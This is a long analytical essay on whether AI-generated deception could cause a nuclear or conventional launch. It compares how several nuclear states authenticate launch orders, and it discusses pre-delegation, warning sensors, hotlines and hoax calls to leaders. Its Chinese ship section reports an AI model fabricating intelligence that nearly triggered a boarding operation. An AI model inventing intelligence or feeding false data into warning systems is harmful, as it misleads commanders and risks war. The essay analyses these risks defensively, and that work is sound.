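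The equipment is changing. The Congressional Budget Office put the cost of sustaining and modernising NC3 at $154 billion from 2025 to 2034. Hays says many components used analogue technology and are only now becoming digital, which makes them faster and easier to connect but brings new cyber risks. Knight-Boyle says the old equipment was largely safe from cyberattack because it wasn't connected to the internet. The Pentagon has also looked to commercial systems for some improvements.

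These changes could matter more to a forger than any advance in persuasion. A digital network gives an intruder more places to look for secrets or alter messages, and the same AI agent might be able to both impersonate an officer and break into the network. But modern encryption and better monitoring could also make the new system safer than the old one, and there is too little public evidence to say which effect will be larger.

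In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026), Isabelle Williams calls for a new round of failsafe reviews in every nuclear-armed state. She argues that human control means little if the people in control depend on AI-generated assessments they can't examine. She is mainly concerned with AI that governments adopt themselves, but a review could also cover AI that outsiders use against them. It could examine how officials replace a lost card and test whether duty officers insist on the code when a caller sounds exactly like the president.

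## Do other countries and other weapons have weaker checks?

Outsiders know much less about launch orders in other nuclear-armed states than in the United States. The fullest public comparison, *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019), draws on laws, memoirs, specialist books and a few unnamed officials. Some of its evidence was already old when it was published. For example, its account of Russian codes relies mainly on books from 1993 and 2003.

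Armies publish more about how they pass orders for conventional weapons. These orders often get lighter checks because they are more frequent and a mistake does less damage.

### Who can give the order?

In practically every nuclear-armed state, one leader appears to have the authority to order nuclear use, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 decision making individual versus group process*. In Britain that is the prime minister, and in France and Russia it is the president. The French president doesn't have to consult anyone first. In Russia, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff prepare the authorisation together, but it isn't clear whether the other two can block it.

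China, India and Pakistan give a larger role to committees. In India, the Political Council decides on nuclear matters, though the country's 2017 military doctrine leaves the final decision to the prime minister. In Pakistan, a committee of ministers and military chiefs seeks consensus but can decide by majority vote if that fails. China's Central Military Commission controls its nuclear forces. Xi Jinping chairs the commission and was its only civilian member in 2019, so Lewis and Tertrais think the decision would probably be his.

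A committee is harder to impersonate than a single leader, but only if the people who receive the order can tell that the committee met. If they just get a message in its name, they depend on codes, as an American crew does.

A change of leader can also cause uncertainty. A British prime minister can secretly name up to three deputies to take nuclear decisions if the prime minister is killed. Dominic Raab stood in for Boris Johnson when Johnson was ill with COVID-19 in 2020. *When the world's at stake*, from War on the Rocks, recounts that a minister refused to say whether Raab could order nuclear use. The secrecy makes it harder for an impostor to know whom to imitate. But staff may have to accept an order from someone whose voice and habits they barely know, which gives them more reason to rely on codes.

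### How do the forces know an order is genuine?

A British prime minister gives the launch order from a secure site with special communications. Two specially cleared officials, one civilian and one military, must be available to authenticate it. Two people then handle the message at every stage, according to Gower's *United Kingdom* (2019). On the submarine, two officers other than the captain authenticate and decode the message with cryptographic material that matches the set used in the prime minister's presence. Gower, a retired rear admiral who worked on these arrangements until 2014, used only public information.

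In France, the president has a personal code, and the head of the president's military staff reportedly confirms the order with a second one. A separate "security chain", which usually includes a dedicated gendarmerie unit, verifies the order alongside the people who carry it out. One of its tasks is to ensure that the forces do exactly what the president ordered, so it checks that the order hasn't been altered as well as where it came from.

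Russian leaders have briefcases called Chegets, which entered service in 1985. The president and the defence minister reportedly have one each, and the chief of the General Staff probably has a third. The briefcases connect to a dedicated network, Kazbek, which carries the leaders' permission to use nuclear weapons. The General Staff holds the launch codes and sends the order to the forces. At least until the early 1990s, the General Staff and the commanders of the forces had to send two different codes.

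An impostor who stole a Cheget would still need the General Staff's codes to launch, but the officers who hold those codes may be able to launch without a Cheget. Bruce Blair described the Soviet arrangement as giving political leaders the right to use the weapons and the military the ability to use them. An impostor would therefore gain more by deceiving the officers who hold the codes than by imitating the president to a missile crew.

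China reportedly uses special codes and a sequence of checks, several of which need two officers, and a launch stops automatically if any check fails. This description comes from a 2008 book, and China's forces have changed a great deal since then. The General Staff also practised sending orders straight to launch units, bypassing the headquarters in between. That saves time but removes people who might notice a false order. If communications fail, teams from the central command can reportedly deliver launch orders in person, which an impostor could not imitate by telephone.

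In India, the national security adviser probably authenticates the prime minister's order, though analysts infer this from the adviser's position between the political leaders and the forces. Pakistani officials describe separate codes for authorising use and for enabling the weapons. A former official said that three people each held part of the enabling code.

### British submarines need no code from shore

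Lewis and Tertrais list the United States, Russia, France and Pakistan as countries known to have coded locks such as permissive action links. Britain's only nuclear weapons are now its submarine missiles, which have no such locks.

Hansard (1995) records a British minister declining to say whether the missiles would have coded locks. AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007) quotes a defence ministry statement that such locks are "not relevant", because a launch needs a coordinated effort by key members of a crew of 150. Gower gives the further reason that Britain wants its submarines to be able to retaliate even if an attack has destroyed the government and its communications, so each one sails with everything it needs to launch.

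The missing lock matters most if the crew acts without an order or believes a false one. It is little help to a caller with a cloned voice, because the crew expects an authenticated, encrypted message. But the crew, like an American submarine crew, can't easily call back to check an order.

Britain's low readiness provides some protection. Its missiles have had no targets set since 1994 and are normally at several days' notice to fire. A sudden order to launch would look strange, and an impostor might first have to forge orders to raise the submarine's readiness and set its targets. But crews spend part of each patrol practising at very high readiness, so that notice period doesn't always apply. Their firing drills use separate encryption and dummy information so that nobody can confuse a drill with a real order, a safeguard that Hawaii's 2018 missile drill lacked.

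Crew members may also use their own judgement. Robert Forsyth, a former officer on Britain's earlier Polaris submarines, wrote in response to Gower that he and a fellow officer had agreed not to fire without evidence that Britain was under attack. Their agreement might have stopped a forged order for a first strike, but would also have stopped a genuine one. Gower called the agreement insubordination that left a hole in the country's security.

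China, India and Pakistan have traditionally kept warheads apart from missiles in peacetime. A deceived missile crew then cannot launch a nuclear weapon until other people, who may be under a separate chain of command, deliver the warhead. This protection is weakening. A submarine on nuclear patrol has to carry its warheads, and India's 2017 doctrine puts all warheads under the military command that controls the missiles. There is little public evidence about whether Chinese or Indian weapons also have coded locks.

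### Pre-delegation and faked conditions

Under pre-delegation, commanders can use nuclear weapons without a fresh order if certain conditions are met, usually including an attack and the loss of contact with the leader. A deceiver would have to make a commander believe that these conditions had been met, but wouldn't have to imitate the leader.

Commanders can lose contact with their superiors for ordinary reasons. Daniel Ellsberg, a former US nuclear war planner, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that in the late 1950s the US commander in the Pacific regularly lost touch with Washington for part of the day. The commander had passed his authority down to officers who sometimes lost touch with him too. Loss of contact was one of the conditions for nuclear use, so that condition could be met on a normal day.

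Other delegations of nuclear authority had tighter limits. From 1965 until 1992, the head of the joint US-Canadian air defence command could use nuclear weapons under specific conditions of attack, but had to try repeatedly to reach civilian leaders first. He could use only low-yield defensive weapons over the two countries or their waters, which reduced the harm a deceived commander could do. Britain's bomber command also had authority during the Cold War to retaliate if a nuclear attack had taken place and no political leader could be reached.

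**Letters of last resort** are the current British version. Soon after taking office, each prime minister writes to the captain of each of the four missile submarines with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the government. Past options have included retaliating, not retaliating, using the captain's own judgement and joining an allied force. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, the letter is kept in a safe on board with the material needed to arm the missiles.

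Before opening the letter, the captain must complete a long series of checks to establish that the devastating attack has happened. One of them is widely said to be whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. A deceiver would have to defeat all the checks, which probably means blocking or faking many kinds of communication at once. Even then, the letter might tell the captain not to fire.

**Perimeter**, the Russian system of last resort, has three conditions, according to Lewis and Tertrais:

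1. The Kremlin or the General Staff has switched the system on.
2. Nuclear explosions on Russian territory have been confirmed.
3. All contact with the political and military leadership has been lost.

Officers on duty can then launch rockets that transmit the firing order to the surviving forces. People often call Perimeter "Dead Hand", but Lewis and Tertrais use that name for a fully automatic version that Soviet planners considered and never built. A cloned voice might mislead the officers about whether Moscow had survived, but it couldn't produce the physical signs of a nuclear explosion. Someone might feed false readings into the sensors, though that would be an attack on the technology. A Russian general said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but its present design and condition aren't public.

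People can also misread the conditions without a false order or any attempt to deceive them. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, US warships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, the captain thought that war had started and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. The three senior officers on board had to agree, and the refusal of one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, prevented the launch.

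Current arrangements in other countries are uncertain. Pakistan's 2010 law allowed the head of its nuclear command authority to delegate powers to two senior officers, who could delegate them further. Pakistan abolished one of those officers' posts in 2025, so older accounts of its command structure are out of date. North Korea adopted a law in 2022 that provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system, but it hasn't explained how anyone would confirm such an attack.

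### Orders over the radio

Conventional forces need checks that work for thousands of people. US Army radio manuals describe printed code tables, which units replace regularly. Operators use them to challenge another station and check its reply, or to attach a code to a message when the receiving station has to stay silent. Many forces also use encrypted radios and data links, so an outsider can't simply join the conversation.

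The pressure of combat makes these checks easy to skip, and the German pilots in Operation Corona had no time for them. A table shared among many units also has more holders than a nuclear authenticator, and losing one copy can expose the whole network until everyone has a new table.

Conventional missiles generally have nothing like a permissive action link. Commanders well below the national leader can often order their use, so an impostor has more people to imitate and more people to deceive. If each of 200 officers had a 1% chance of accepting a false order, the chance that at least one would accept it would be about 87%. This assumes that the officers decide independently and don't warn each other, but a well-run force would make sure they shared warnings.

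Air defence has the shortest deadlines, because an aircraft or missile may be only minutes away. Commanders therefore set rules for firing in advance, a conventional form of pre-delegation. Under "weapons hold", US crews may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire at targets they have identified as hostile. "Weapons free" lets them fire at anything they haven't identified as friendly.

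A deceiver could imitate the commander who changes the rule, or make a harmless aircraft seem hostile. Crews guard against the second deception with radar, flight plans and electronic systems that challenge an aircraft to identify itself. A correct coded reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply doesn't prove it is hostile, since the equipment may have failed.

### Passing on the shoot-down order in 2001

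On 11 September 2001, US officials had to pass on an order that hardly anyone had expected to give. The 9/11 Commission's final report (2004) reconstructs what happened:

1. Shortly after 10:10 a.m., a military aide told Vice President Dick Cheney, in a shelter under the White House, that a hijacked aircraft was approaching Washington. Cheney authorised fighters to engage it.
2. Cheney and President George W. Bush later said that Bush had approved this in an earlier call, but the commission found no documentary evidence of that call. At the suggestion of a White House official, Cheney rang Bush at 10:18 and got confirmation.
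3. The order went through the Pentagon's command centre to the air defence command, where a general's staff sent it out on a chat system at 10:31.
4. Officers at the regional air defence centre received it but didn't pass it to their pilots, because they weren't sure how the pilots should act on it.

Leaders in Washington believed that the pilots had permission to shoot, but the pilots had been told only to identify aircraft. The hijacked aircraft, United Airlines Flight 93, had crashed at 10:03, before Cheney gave the order.

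A second version of the order went through the Secret Service. General David Wherley, who commanded Air National Guard fighters near Washington, received it from an agent with a telephone at each ear. The agent was relaying instructions from a colleague at the White House, who said they came from the vice president. Wherley told his pilots to fly "weapons free", which left the decision to shoot with the lead pilot. Bush and Cheney told the commission that they hadn't known about these fighters.

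Nobody was impersonating anyone, and Wherley had good reason to trust the Secret Service. But the commission's account doesn't mention a code check on the instructions he received, and he never spoke to Cheney. An impostor who had got into that chain of calls might have needed only a believable story. The emergency also exposed the other side of the "always/never" problem, because a genuine order sent through the slower, regular military route failed to reach the pilots.

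Later that month, US officials said that Bush had authorised certain generals to order a shoot-down if there was no time to reach him. This made a genuine order more likely to arrive in time, but it also increased the number of people an impostor could imitate to give a false one.

### How far can the countries be compared?

| Country | Who can authorise use | How the forces authenticate the order | Could the people holding the weapon use it without an outside code? | Limits of the evidence |
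|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Prime minister or a secret deputy | Two people at each stage | Yes, if enough of the crew act together | Good outline from a former official, but few details |
| France | President | President's code, reportedly a second code, and a separate security chain | Reportedly not | Relies partly on personal testimony |
| Russia | President, perhaps with others | Codes from the General Staff | Probably not | Detailed, but mostly old |
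| China | Central Military Commission | Codes and steps that need two officers | Unclear | Old, indirect and disputed |
| India | Prime minister, through the Political Council | Probably through the national security adviser | Unclear | Partly analysts' inference |
| Pakistan | Committee chaired by the prime minister | Separate codes, with two or three people | Officials say not | Official claims from before the 2025 changes |

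These entries can't be used as a ranking. Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues (2019) note that national systems differ technically and have no common performance standards. A country that publishes little may have excellent checks or poor ones.

The evidence on China is uncertain. *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* (Cunningham, 2019) describes a system built mainly for land-based missiles that was adding submarines and early warning. A commentary in The Washington Times (2019) praised the research but called the mainstream view it summarised "almost certainly wrong", arguing that China and Russia hide their real arrangements behind disinformation. That is possible, but the same secrecy makes the commentary's claim hard to test.

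Which country is more exposed depends on whether the deceiver tries to forge a message, win over a crew or fake an attack. Britain has no coded locks, so it relies more on its crews, but its usual notice to fire of several days gives people longer to discover a fraud. A US land-based missile has stronger technical barriers but can leave its silo within minutes of an order.

The difference between nuclear and conventional orders is clearer. In all six countries, the public evidence suggests that a nuclear order needs more than a familiar voice. Conventional forces also use codes, but they give more people the authority to act and often less time to check, so a faked voice is more likely to cause a conventional attack than a nuclear one.

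## Could a leader be deceived into giving a genuine order?

If a president believes faked evidence of an attack and orders a launch, every code in the launch chain will still match, because the order is genuine even though the reasons for it are false.

Someone who deceives a president into giving a genuine order doesn't have to imitate the president or obtain a secret. The Stanford researcher Herbert Lin (2025), in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, lists exposing decision-makers to disinformation separately from interfering with command systems. A US president can order a nuclear launch without anyone's agreement, so in principle a deceiver has to mislead only one person. In practice, presidents learn about attacks from officers and advisers, so the deceiver must also mislead them or reach the president without them.

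A leader might wrongly believe that missiles are in the air, that an enemy is about to launch them, or that another leader has just made a threat. Warning sensors can show whether missiles are in the air, but not what an enemy intends or who was really on the telephone. A deceiver would therefore find it easier to mislead a leader about an enemy's intentions than about a missile attack already under way.

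### From a false video to a launch

Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Foreign Affairs, 2025) that a deepfake could convince the leader of a nuclear-armed state that an enemy's first strike was under way. She doesn't set out a single chain of events, but her argument depends on roughly four steps, and each step after the first happens only if something else also goes wrong.

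1. **False material reaches the president or a close adviser.** This is easy. Dumbacher notes that President Trump and many of his advisers sometimes repost deepfakes on social media.
2. **The president misreads a real event because of it.** Dumbacher's examples are Russian missile tests that look like the start of an attack, and Chinese live-fire exercises that look like an attack on US allies. The people who track tests and exercises for a living would have to be absent, unsure or ignored.
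3. **Officials fail to correct the mistake.** They would look at satellite data on known military sites, recent statements by foreign leaders, foreign news and social media. The fake could have spread to the news and social media, but it wouldn't change what a US satellite sees.
4. **The president orders a launch before the truth comes out.** US and Russian forces can launch on warning, before enemy missiles land. The president would have to reject the alternative, which Dumbacher mentions, of waiting to see whether anything hits.

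The first step has already happened, but there is no public case of the other three following from it. Dumbacher cites the 2022 Zelensky surrender video and a 2023 fake in which Vladimir Putin appeared to announce full mobilisation. Some members of the public believed the Putin video, but neither fake is known to have led a government to take military action. The examples therefore don't establish her claim that AI can already make leaders see an attack that isn't there. That claim is a judgement about what the technology could do.

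Dumbacher also worries that AI inside the warning system might report an attack that isn't happening. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so engineers would have to train such a system on missile tests, space-tracking data and invented examples. People with average familiarity with AI tend to defer to its output, and they often can't see how it reached a conclusion. An enemy could also exploit these weaknesses. Sharon Weiner, a professor of international relations, told Coda Story that an intruder might feed a system unreliable data instead of shutting it down.

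### The Chinese ship that wasn't carrying nuclear parts

A case that CNN reported in September 2026 shows how a machine's error can become the reason for a genuine military order. Toyo Keizai's *米中AI覇権競争には軍事衝突のリスクが潜んでいた*, a Japanese article, summarises the report:

1. The US military received intelligence that a Chinese ship in Middle Eastern waters was secretly carrying parts for nuclear weapons.
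2. Aircraft took off with armed troops who were to board the ship and seize the cargo.
3. Minutes before the operation began, officials who were still checking the intelligence found that an AI model had made it up.

An analyst at a US special operations command had used the model, which seems to have mixed secret signals intelligence with material from the internet. One person familiar with the incident said it could have started a war with China. The summaries differ. Toyo Keizai puts the incident in the spring, while Lebanon24's *هل يحتاج العالم إلى معاهدة لحماية الحقيقة من الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* puts it in September and says the analyst had asked a chatbot to interpret the ship's cargo list.

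According to Lebanon24, the false claim went into an intelligence report, so the people planning the operation probably took it for an analyst's work. Nobody was trying to deceive anyone, and no commander had decided to let a machine choose a target. But an outsider who planted a false claim in such a report could benefit from the same trust.

Officials kept looking for confirmation after the aircraft had left, and this ordinary check worked. They had time to do so and could call the troops back, whereas a missile crew would have had neither advantage.

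### Three crises and a flood of false reports

Lin worries more about the quantity of fakes than about a single convincing one. His article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, notes that language models can produce enormous volumes of misleading material and need little expertise to use, so more people could attempt deception. His three hypothetical scenarios involve Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that sets off a crisis in Europe (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026).

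According to Drollette (2026), in *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat*, AI makes each crisis worse by shaping perceptions, contaminating intelligence and confusing the signals that nuclear-armed states send each other. An extract in the Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment might lead to an increased* (2026) describes how the harm builds up:

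- **False reports overload the analysts.** Deepfakes, invented eyewitnesses and altered satellite images all have to be treated as possible leads. This works only if analysts can't quickly set aside material of unknown origin.
- **Some of it gets into early assessments and crisis briefings.** Lin thinks it often has more influence there than traditional intelligence. The people who write the briefings would have to include unverified claims, and the government's own satellites and intercepts would have to be silent or ambiguous.
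- **Leaders feel they have less time and think less clearly.** They would also have to accept that the deadline is real.

A false report could be most dangerous once it leads one side to put its forces on alert, because the other side sees a real alert and may respond with its own. Each side then has accurate evidence that the other is preparing for war. Better deepfake detection wouldn't help by that stage, and someone would have to explain to the other side how the alert began.

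The chance of catching such a deception differs across the three settings. Around Taiwan, the United States and China both have ships, aircraft and satellites that could check a claim that a warship had been sunk, though both would have to believe their own forces over a viral video. North Korea has far fewer ways to see what is happening, and its leaders may fear losing a small arsenal if they wait, so a fake aimed at Pyongyang might have to get past fewer checks than one aimed at Washington. A large NATO exercise looks in some ways like preparation for an attack. For a fake to convince Russia that an attack was coming, Russia would have to disbelieve NATO's announcements about the exercise, and its own observations would have to be inconclusive.

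The conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 was a partial test of Lin's fears. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* reports that AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread on social media, along with fabricated satellite images of destroyed airfields. The centre says the fakes could easily have widened the conflict. But Carnegie Endowment's *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century* (2026) cites studies by Indian and Pakistani analysts who concluded that neither side made a nuclear threat or thought the other had made one. If they are right, the fake alert didn't deceive either government.

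The false alert is only one case, and the governments may have been lucky. It also spread in public, where experts and officials could examine it. A private call to one leader would have faced less scrutiny.

Leaders can also spread disinformation without believing it. In October 2022 Russia claimed that Ukraine was going to set off a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. According to Drollette's summary, the researcher Polina Sinovets argues that Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to support the claim, so that he could justify using a nuclear weapon himself. On her account, he wanted to frighten Ukraine and its allies while 20,000 to 30,000 Russian troops withdrew from part of southern Kherson. A false story like this might persuade officers or the public to accept an order even if the leader who gives it knows the story is false.

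### What two kinds of sensor can settle

The US preference for two kinds of sensor is the best protection against a false belief that missiles are on their way, because a deepfake produces no signal on either. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket soon after launch, and radar detects the missile itself some minutes later, when it rises above the horizon.

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet command centre when the satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he couldn't be sure. He later said that he didn't trust the new system, that ground radar had shown nothing, and that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had apparently triggered the alarm.

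Dumbacher writes that the world avoided disaster only because of Petrov's judgement. That may give Petrov too much credit, since more senior officers would also have had to believe the alarm, and radar would still have shown no missiles. But Petrov relied on his sense of what an American attack would look like, and a deceiver could influence that.

A deceiver could change what officers conclude from an alarm without touching the sensor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an alarm is 100 times more likely to sound during a real attack than at any other moment. On a quiet day, when officers put the chance of an attack at one in a million, the alarm raises it to about one in 10,000, and they can reasonably assume a fault. If false reports and a fake speech have already convinced them that the chance is one in 100, the same alarm raises it to about 50%.

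The second sensor can correct this. If radar would miss a real attack only one time in 100, a clear radar screen brings the officers' estimate back down to about 1%. But they have to wait for the radar and trust it over everything else they have seen and heard.

Two sensors also help less if their data passes through the same computer. On 9 November 1979, a recording of a simulated missile attack got into the live US warning system. Lin (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that a realistic training tape contains all the sensor data that a real attack would produce, so an AI that judged only by that data would almost certainly have reported an attack. People realised the alarm was false by looking for evidence elsewhere. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* reports that air-defence aircraft took off, but built-in checks exposed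 the mistake in under six minutes. None of the aircraft carried nuclear weapons.

Eurasia Review describes a modern version, in which one AI assistant summarises a fictional missile strike from an exercise, another turns the summary into a briefing, and a third uses the briefing to recommend a response. If the "exercise" label disappears, an officer sees three reports that agree but all come from one invented event. The fake chief executive and fake lawyer in the New York fraud gave their victims the same false sense of confirmation.

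Even when two sensors agree, they show only that missiles are flying. In Dumbacher's example of a Russian test, satellites and radar would both correctly report a launch. Sensors would also do little to disprove a false story about a smuggled bomb or an enemy attack supposedly planned for the next day.

### How much time does a leader have?

The usual estimate is that a president would have less than ten minutes to decide, but AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) gives 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and weigh a response. The estimates probably measure different things. A land-based missile takes up to half an hour to arrive, but officers use some of that time to assess the warning and reach the president, and launch crews need some at the end.

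AI Frontiers warns that hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could cut the total window to under ten minutes. Satellites can still detect the heat from the rocket that launches a glider. But the glider then flies lower than a ballistic missile, so ground radar detects it later. The president may therefore have to decide before radar can confirm or contradict the satellite warning.

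When a deadline is short, the first account a leader hears has an advantage. AI Frontiers says leaders tend to fix on the earliest ideas they hear, which longer discussion might have disproved. During the Cuban missile crisis, US officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days and later rejected them. If a convincing fake reaches a leader before a sober assessment does, advisers have to correct a false belief as well as supply the facts.

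But the deadline is partly a choice. A leader who waits half an hour will learn for certain whether a reported attack was real, because the missiles will either land or not. Dumbacher argues that the United States can put accuracy ahead of speed because enough of its forces would survive to retaliate. She suggests giving intelligence staff a set period to validate the information behind a launch decision, or requiring a president to confer with congressional leaders before a first strike.

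Waiting is riskier for a country whose weapons an enemy could destroy on the ground. It also doesn't expose every kind of deception. A leader considering a first strike because of a supposed enemy plan can't test the claim by waiting to see whether a missile lands. That leader may have days to check the story, but a patient deceiver can use that time to add to it.

### When one leader telephones another

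A fake call from another leader bypasses the sensors. The most serious known case is the 2008 call to Pakistan's president from someone posing as India's foreign minister. *Playing Telephone* (Walker, 2022), a study for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in California, lists about 20 successful hoax calls to senior politicians since 2003. Two Miami radio presenters reached Hugo Chávez of Venezuela by posing as Fidel Castro, and a few months later reached Castro by posing as Chávez.

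A Russian comedy duo known as Vovan and Lexus made most of the calls on the list. Their targets included several people close to nuclear decisions:

- In 2019 they reached President Emmanuel Macron of France by posing as Ukraine's new president, Volodymyr Zelensky.
- In March 2022 Ben Wallace, the British defence secretary, spoke to a supposed Ukrainian prime minister. A person claiming to work at the Ukrainian embassy had emailed a government department, which forwarded the request to the defence ministry.

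The British government blamed the Russian state for the calls to its ministers, but the pair deny working for it. Walker finds both possibilities worrying, because either an adversary can easily arrange false calls between leaders or two comedians can do it without help. Other callers on the list had no apparent link to any government. In 2018 the American comedian John Melendez posed as a senator and reached President Trump aboard Air Force One (Kelleher, 2018, *‘Stuttering John’ Prank Call to Trump May Be Funny*).

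Walker suggests that leaders overestimate how well they know each other. They meet at summits and may not notice a slightly different voice or turn of phrase. A clone would remove the difference in voice, but these callers mostly succeeded without one. They got through because officials accepted the story and passed the call up. Each official who passed it up made the call seem more legitimate to the next.

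A leader who answers a personal phone doesn't have even that weak protection. Axios' *Trump might be the most accessible president ever* (2025) describes this as an opening for spies and scammers. In Trump's first term, advisers urged him to replace his social media phone every month, but he reportedly went several months without having it checked for security.

None of the calls on Walker's list is known to have changed a military decision. Most of the callers wanted embarrassing remarks to publish, so they prolonged the conversation and became increasingly outrageous. Someone who wanted to cause a war might need only a brief, plausible threat, or a false assurance that an ally was about to attack. The deception would also have to last until the leader acted, while staff prepared a response and perhaps called the other government about it.

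### Can hotlines be made harder to fake?

A hotline, a communication channel that two governments set up in advance for a crisis, makes impersonation harder because a stranger can't dial into it. The hotline between Washington and Moscow, which dates from 1963, was also built to carry text rather than speech, so a cloned voice would have been useless on it. But many leaders also talk by ordinary telephone, video call or messaging app.

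The Institute for Security and Technology returned to the subject in *Securing the Signal* (Steins, 2025), which examines four ways crisis channels can fail.

| What goes wrong | Steins' example | Proposed remedy | What the remedy leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two sides don't share rules for using the line | The US–Russian line in Syria | Voluntary rules and regular use | Either side can break the rules |
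| One side uses the line for threats, or delays talking | China's reluctance to discuss better channels until broader security improves | A commitment to answer at any hour | Nobody can force a government to answer |
| An impostor poses as a leader | A fake video of the mayor of Kyiv | Fingerprint, iris or other biometric checks | A genuine leader can still lie |
| An attack disables the line | An electromagnetic pulse or a cyberattack | A network with satellite links and protected circuits | High cost, and rivals may see it as preparation for war |

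The Syrian case had the most serious consequences, and it involved no impostor. US and Russian forces in Syria had a communication line for staying out of each other's way, but over time Russia began using it for vague threats, and each side came to doubt the other's messages. Russia eventually warned US forces to leave a position before an attack, and the Americans replied that they were staying. According to Steins, Russia misread their intentions and went ahead, and dozens of Russians were killed or wounded. The American reply had arrived, but Russia didn't believe it or didn't understand it.

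Steins argues that governments should stop treating impersonation as a hypothetical danger. He cites fake video calls with European officials and AI imitations of heads of state, and warns that a convincing fake could prompt a military response when speed matters more than caution. He mainly proposes putting a biometric check on each hotline device, so that only a verified person could send a critical message. He rates iris and retinal scans as the most secure. He gives voiceprints a "high" risk of misuse, which fits the evidence on cloned voices, but oddly still includes them among his options. Walker had recommended voice-recognition software three years earlier, when clones were less convincing.

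A fingerprint or iris scan would stop most impostors telephoning from outside, but it shares some weaknesses with a president's card. An injured leader might be unable to use the device, and a deputy would need to be enrolled in advance. Rival governments might also refuse to share biometric data or trust each other's equipment. Steins acknowledges those objections.

He also suggests preset codes for particular messages, such as "No launch detected". These would reduce the risk of mistranslation, and a secret code that changed each time would also make messages hard to forge. But a rival government that had launched an attack could send the same code. Leaders can only judge whether such a message is true by comparing it with their own sensor data or with the sender's visible actions, such as recalling bombers.

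The less technical proposals may be more useful here. Steins wants governments to give notice of missile tests and to use their lines regularly, as the US and Russian risk-reduction centres have done with daily exchanges. Staff who talk every day are more likely to spot a stranger. Notice of a test would also weaken Dumbacher's scenario, because officials would already have an innocent explanation for the launch.

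Dumbacher wrote in December 2025 that the United States had a hotline with Russia but none with China. Steins' account suggests that getting China to answer is the greater difficulty, since China refused to respond after the United States found a Chinese surveillance balloon over US territory in 2023.

### Would a leader trust a machine?

AI Frontiers argues that fears about AI and nuclear war are mostly misplaced. It says political leaders trust their own judgement too much to let a machine make the most important decision of their lives, or to follow its advice against their instincts, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. It adds that opponents can easily manipulate AI systems, and that there is no data from past nuclear wars to train them on. It also cites a study of over 9,000 AI-related requests from the Chinese military, none of which sought AI for nuclear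 decisions.

This is a good answer to the worry that a government will put software in charge of its missiles, but a much weaker answer to the worry about deception. A president who would never take advice from a chatbot may still take a call from an ally or watch a video of an enemy general. If the ally's voice or the general's face is synthetic, the president is relying on AI without knowing it. Confidence could make things worse if it leads a president to trust a familiar voice over a cautious briefing. Dumbacher warns that policymakers may believe what they see on their own devices over an intelligence assessment.

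AI Frontiers accepts much of this. It says that deepfakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, and lists misperception as one way AI makes war more likely. But the US and Pakistani leaders it mentions reacted to AI-generated images online, which is far less serious than ordering an attack. The case of the Chinese ship also limits the sceptical argument, because AI can influence commanders through an analyst's report without anyone choosing to defer to a machine.

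The diplomatic promises have the same gap. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping issued matching, nonbinding statements that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan calls the consensus encouraging but says it overshadows a harder problem, that AI elsewhere in the system may give leaders false confidence in the information they receive. A government could keep the promise and still launch because of a deepfake, since a human would have made the decision.

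ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, in which former US officials who worked on the issue discuss the agreement, calls it "only the starting point". New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* says national leaders are highly likely to make increasing use of AI to support nuclear decisions. On a Lawfare podcast, the journalist Joshua Keating asked what it means to have a human in the loop if all the human's information comes from AI.

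The US promise to keep a human in the loop is somewhat broader than the statement with China, because it also covers the actions that inform a president's decision. France has endorsed similar wording. Lin doubts that governments could agree on stricter limits, since even very intrusive inspections might not show how a country uses AI. A treaty between governments also wouldn't stop a criminal or an extremist group from making a fake.

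### When people stop believing the truth

Fear of fakes can lead people to reject genuine messages. The Cairo Review's *The Future of Democracy in the Age of Deepfakes* describes the "liar's dividend", the advantage that dishonest people gain once anything might be fake. Its example is Trump's baseless claim that his opponents had used AI to create pictures of a large rally. In a crisis, people could disbelieve a genuine warning, reassurance or order.

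After a series of deepfakes and false alarms, a leader may dismiss the first evidence of a real attack. An attacker could encourage this by releasing obvious fakes beforehand. The United States would probably lose the chance to launch before missiles land, though its submarines could still retaliate. A country with a small, exposed arsenal might lose most of it. It can be hard to judge which warnings are real. The broadcaster Voice of America counted 135 Russian "nuclear threats" between February 2022 and December 2024, and the Carnegie Endowment thinks most of them didn't deserve to be taken seriously. But in the autumn of 2022 there was evidence that Russian military leaders were preparing for the possible use of a nuclear weapon, and an analyst who had learned to ignore such threats might have missed it.

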